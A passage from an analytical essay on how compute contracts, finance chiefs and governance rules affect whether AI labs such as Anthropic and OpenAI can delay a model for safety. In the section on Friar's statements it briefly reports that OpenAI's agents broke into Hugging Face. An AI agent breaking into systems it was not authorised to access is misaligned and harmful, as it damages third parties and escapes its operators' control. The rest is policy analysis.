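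Most of the companies chose between projects by estimating what each was worth in today's money. But Graham and colleagues found that they also commonly relied on the reputation of the manager who proposed the project and on senior managers' "gut feel."

A chief executive can also put pressure on the finance chief. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, considered whether finance chiefs take part in false accounting for the money or because they give in to the chief executive. Finance chiefs at the offending companies had about as much to gain from a higher share price as those at similar honest companies, which suggests that money was not the reason. The chief executives at the offending companies had more to gain than those at the honest ones, and they also had more power.

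Regulators' descriptions of the cases also suggested that finance chiefs acted under pressure from their chief executives. But these are only the cases that regulators caught, and accused finance chiefs have good reason to blame the boss. At WorldCom, the finance chief directed the false entries himself. Still, pressure is the better general explanation, because finance chiefs faced heavy legal costs and had no unusual financial reward to offset them.

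### Which protections have support?

Direct access to the board has the most support, based on the small group of banks that Aebi and colleagues studied. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk chief's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, they found that lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the board's oversight. Access probably helps most when directors meet often and ask questions.

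It is less clear whether directors should have experience in finance. Ellul and Yerramilli counted it as a strength, but Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from finance did no better in the crisis, and in some tests did worse. This may be because people who have spent their careers in an industry share its blind spots.

For finance chiefs, the closest equivalent is a direct line to the audit committee. Finance chiefs at some companies already have one, according to the Foster School of Business's *Who Cooks the Books?*, which includes interviews with two of Feng's co-authors. A seat on the board would also give a finance chief access, but the pressure would remain if the chief executive could still end the finance chief's career.

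There is only indirect evidence that protecting finance chiefs from dismissal changes what companies do. Florackis and Sainani (2020) cite research by Leone and Liu, who found that finance chiefs were more likely to lose their jobs after accounting irregularities at companies with powerful chief executives. They also cite a survey in which finance chiefs said that pressure to comply and obey affected their reporting decisions. It is reasonable to infer that a finance chief who is harder to fire would object more often. The company might not make better investments as a result, because a finance chief who is wrong would also be harder to remove.

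The evidence for separating pay from the project is even weaker. None of these researchers compared finance chiefs whose bonuses depended on a particular deal with those whose bonuses did not. Feng and colleagues' result suggests that changing the finance chief's shareholding would do little about false accounting, because the chief executive had the stronger incentive. The case for separate pay rests mostly on the common-sense view that someone who earns a bonus when a data center contract closes is a poor judge of whether to sign it.

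### From banks to AI labs

Skill at managing a bank's risk may not carry over to managing an AI lab's spending. A bank's risk chief oversees thousands of loans and can tighten the rules when early results are bad, while a lab's finance chief sees a few enormous contracts, most of them hard to reverse, and may not learn for years whether one was wise. Ellul and Yerramilli also found no clear effect on mortgage holdings, which is a further reason for doubt.

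The studies also focus on the 2008 financial crisis, after which a risk chief who had held a bank back was bound to look good, much as Amy Hood's caution at Microsoft looked bad in a boom. Aebi and colleagues warn that stronger risk functions may reduce performance in normal times. Ellul and Yerramilli found that high-scoring banks were more profitable even in ordinary years, but their shares did no better. A lab's directors can expect investors to notice the drawbacks of caution long before any benefits.

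Banks also have unusual reasons to take risks. They borrow most of their money, and insured depositors have little reason to care how a bank uses it. A lab has no insured depositors, and its lenders and suppliers can refuse to sign contracts with it. An internal check should therefore be somewhat less necessary at a lab, unless the suppliers are also shareholders who profit from larger orders.

The findings on overconfidence probably apply best to AI labs, because they concern how people judge uncertainty rather than how banks work. Finance chiefs gave far too narrow ranges when forecasting the stock market, which has many decades of records. A lab forecasting demand for 2029 has only a few years of sales to learn from, so its ranges should be much wider, but there is little reason to think they are.

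## Can a lab with fixed compute bills afford to delay a model for safety?

A lab that finds a new model unsafe has to delay selling it, but under take-or-pay contracts it still owes its suppliers the same amount. The more compute it has promised to buy, the more it needs the next model's revenue to arrive on time. A chief executive who signs a larger contract for 2029 therefore makes it harder for the lab to hold back a model that year.

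Late in 2026, Anthropic had enough cash to delay a model for several months, but it could still lose customers and the confidence of its investors if it did.

### What different delays cost

A lab that delays training still has its chips. It can use them to serve customers, run smaller experiments or test existing models, so it loses little money at first. The lab loses revenue months later, when its next model comes out late.

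Delaying a finished model hurts the lab sooner. The lab has already paid for the training, customers may be waiting, and the chips it reserved to run the model may sit idle. Some customers will switch to a rival's newer model, and others may stay only if the lab lowers its prices. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contract discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. The lab's own researchers can often keep using the unreleased model, so a late release need not slow research.

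Moving compute from research to customers can bring in money if customers are waiting for capacity, as Anthropic's were in 2026, but the lab's next models will then improve more slowly.

The lab loses that option if it has ordered too much compute and has no customers for the spare chips. It is paying for them anyway, so training the next model on them costs almost nothing extra. Overbuying could therefore speed up research just when the lab can least afford a late release.

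### How long Anthropic's cash would last

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and held about $131 billion in cash before its listing. If it had sold nothing for three months, that compute bill would have used about 4 percent of the cash.

But the bill is growing fast. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. The first-half total comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Suppose the bill reached $56 billion a quarter, ten times the second-quarter figure. Three months without sales would then use 43 percent of the $131 billion. This is a severe case because the bill would be about twice the quarterly average Anthropic has committed to between late 2027 and 2030, but the company is likely to sign more contracts.

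The listing and the private share sale also raised Anthropic's cash to about $249 billion before fees, not counting what it has earned and spent since the end of June.

Anthropic would owe its compute bill whether or not it delayed a model, so the cost of a delay is lost revenue. It would probably lose only some of its revenue, since customers can go on using the older models. As a second illustration, suppose a lab has ten times Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, or $116 billion a quarter, and a late model costs it 20 percent of that. It would lose $23 billion in three months, or $93 billion if customers took a year to come back.

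| | Amount | Share of $131 billion | Share of $249 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill, second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | 4% | 2% |
| Compute bill, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 8% | 4% |
| Illustration: ten times the second-quarter bill | $56 billion | 43% | 23% |
| Illustration: 20 percent of revenue lost for a quarter, at ten times the size | $23 billion | 18% | 9% |
| Illustration: the same loss for a year | $93 billion | 71% | 37% |

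*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that at the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic. A delay of a few months would not bankrupt Anthropic, which supports the view that a rich lab can afford to be careful.

But Anthropic also needs this cash for the compute it has already ordered. Williams estimates that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. If a delay only postponed that growth by three months, the cash would cover the gap. If customers left for good, the cash would postpone the shortfall, but Anthropic would still have too much compute.

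Investors may put more pressure on a lab than its bills do. When Anthropic revealed in October that revenue had grown 45 percent in a quarter, investors took it as a slowdown. According to *AI safety and financing worries multiply* (Hof, 2026), the perceived slowdown could cut the company's expected valuation from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. That $500 billion fall is more than 20 times the three-month loss in the second illustration. Anthropic could still pay its suppliers, but its founders and employees would lose money because they own a lot of the stock.

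OpenAI reportedly had about as much cash in late 2026 as Anthropic had before its listing. At its sales rate that autumn, losing 20 percent of revenue for three months would cost OpenAI about $2.5 billion, or 2 percent of that cash. It could easily afford that, but a delayed model would give investors another reason to hesitate when the company was already struggling to raise money. A delay is harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic mainly because OpenAI will need new money sooner.

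### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, Sam Altman or somebody he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, Stokel-Walker reports. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee gets this power from the company's 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general. Outsiders can't easily check how the committee uses it, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about its governance.

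Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses and limits the risks of its models. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report too when Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that its model adds relatively little to the risks from other AI systems.

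It is sensible to require more signatures when a lab argues for releasing a model because a rival has released something similar or is about to. That is nearly always true of some rival, and a lab that needs the revenue has a strong incentive to use the argument.

At both labs, the chief executive ordinarily decides on releases and usually decides how much compute to buy. Altman and Amodei know how a late model would affect their companies' finances, and each would have to explain the damage to investors. The published procedures give the finance chiefs, Sarah Friar and Krishna Rao, no formal vote on a release, but they can still affect the decision by telling the chief executive and the directors what a delay would cost and whether the company can afford it.

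These decisions may come up more often. On November 2, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," which would trigger extra safety rules, Rijo reports. In its November 10 amendment, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### What Anthropic did in November 2026

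On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of data before the lab refines its behavior. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

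*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that make its models more capable. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause on releases probably matters most to the finance chief, because it affects what Anthropic can sell now.

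A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was just a normal gap between training runs. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement. Anthropic's decision to move staff is better evidence that it gave something up, since those people would otherwise have been improving its products.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company only sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing. In October he had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay went further than he had predicted, but Anthropic announced it ten days after the share sale closed, when it had plenty of cash, so it is weak evidence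 of what the company would do in a year when it could barely pay its suppliers.

The delay may also have little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company keeps most of its progress.

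The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model, if Anthropic maintains it as AI progress accelerates. It delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also leave out the main benefit Amodei claimed, since six more weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if they barely changed when any capability arrived.

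Still, the estimates suggest that a delay can cost a lab little money because it changes so little. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial risk, but a lab can fall behind its rivals without the whole field slowing much.

### What Friar has said about slowing down

In September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and other leaders called for slower AI development, Friar said she was not worried that frontier progress would slow, according to *OpenAI首席财务官安抚市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. She argued that work elsewhere would continue even if OpenAI stopped. If development had to slow, she said, OpenAI would choose next steps that offered a strong return on investment. She added that the company had a sound balance sheet and plenty of cash to pay its partners.

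By December she was emphasizing trust more. She said at an event in San Francisco that OpenAI would hold back a model it judged too powerful and not ready, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). She also said the company was spending on AI to earn future rather than immediate revenue.

The two statements are compatible. A finance chief can think that OpenAI has the cash to wait and that releasing a dangerous model would cost it more, in lawsuits and lost customers, than waiting. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, so this risk was a real concern for investors. But Friar does not decide on releases, and promising restraint in general is easier than delaying a particular model that the sales forecast depends on.

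### How to pay for a delay in advance

Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The finance chief would work out which compute bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to its cash, its forecasts for investors and its staff's pay. If bonuses depend on the quarter's revenue, for instance, a delay for safety can reduce employees' pay.

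This test is useful and takes little work, but just before a launch is late to do it. The lab will have signed most of its compute contracts years earlier, so the directors can only learn how bad the result is. They should ask for the same calculation before they approve a large contract, while they can still reduce the minimum or set aside cash for a delay. Finance chiefs tend to be too sure of their forecasts, so the test should also include a much larger loss of revenue than anyone expects.

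Sharma also wants written rules on who can pause a release, what evidence is enough, what must change before work resumes, and who can override the pause. Anyone who overrides it would have to record the reasons before the release, so a chief executive could not go ahead first and explain later. This would not make directors more willing to say no. MF Global's board, for example, approved larger bets after hearing its risk chief's warnings. Enforcement could also be weak. An outside investor who wanted to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust would need to have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year.

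Cancellable contracts make delays cheaper by less than one might expect. If Anthropic gave SpaceXAI 90 days' notice at the start of a 90-day delay, it would pay for the chips throughout the delay and then lose them just as the model was ready. The right to postpone deliveries, or to skip a quarter's minimum and add it to the end of the contract, would be much more useful, though suppliers would charge for it.

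Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute, about half of its compute spending in the third quarter, with long-term capacity. This will save money in most quarters, but leave Anthropic with less spending it can cut if it delays a model.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes moving compute to customers instead. In its example, research to make models more capable falls from 66 percent of a lab's compute to 20 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to just over half. This would slow the lab's research without leaving chips idle, and give it more than twice as much capacity to sell. The extra capacity would have been welcome during the 2026 shortage, but in a weaker market the lab might have to cut prices.

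Outsiders would need a way to check that the lab had moved the compute. Dean and Larsen want labs to log every computing job and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. A lab could cheat by labeling capability research as something else, or by running it on computers outside the count. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to evade, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. They also want labs to include the figures in their financial disclosures, where false statements carry legal liability. A finance chief who had to certify the figures would have a personal reason to check what the researchers were doing.

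If a law required every lab to wait, no lab would lose ground to an American rival by obeying it, though Chinese labs might catch up. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any frontier company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Under such a law, every lab would still owe its suppliers the same amount, and all of them might grow more slowly at once. Cloud companies and lenders that depend on those payments would therefore have a financial reason to oppose it.
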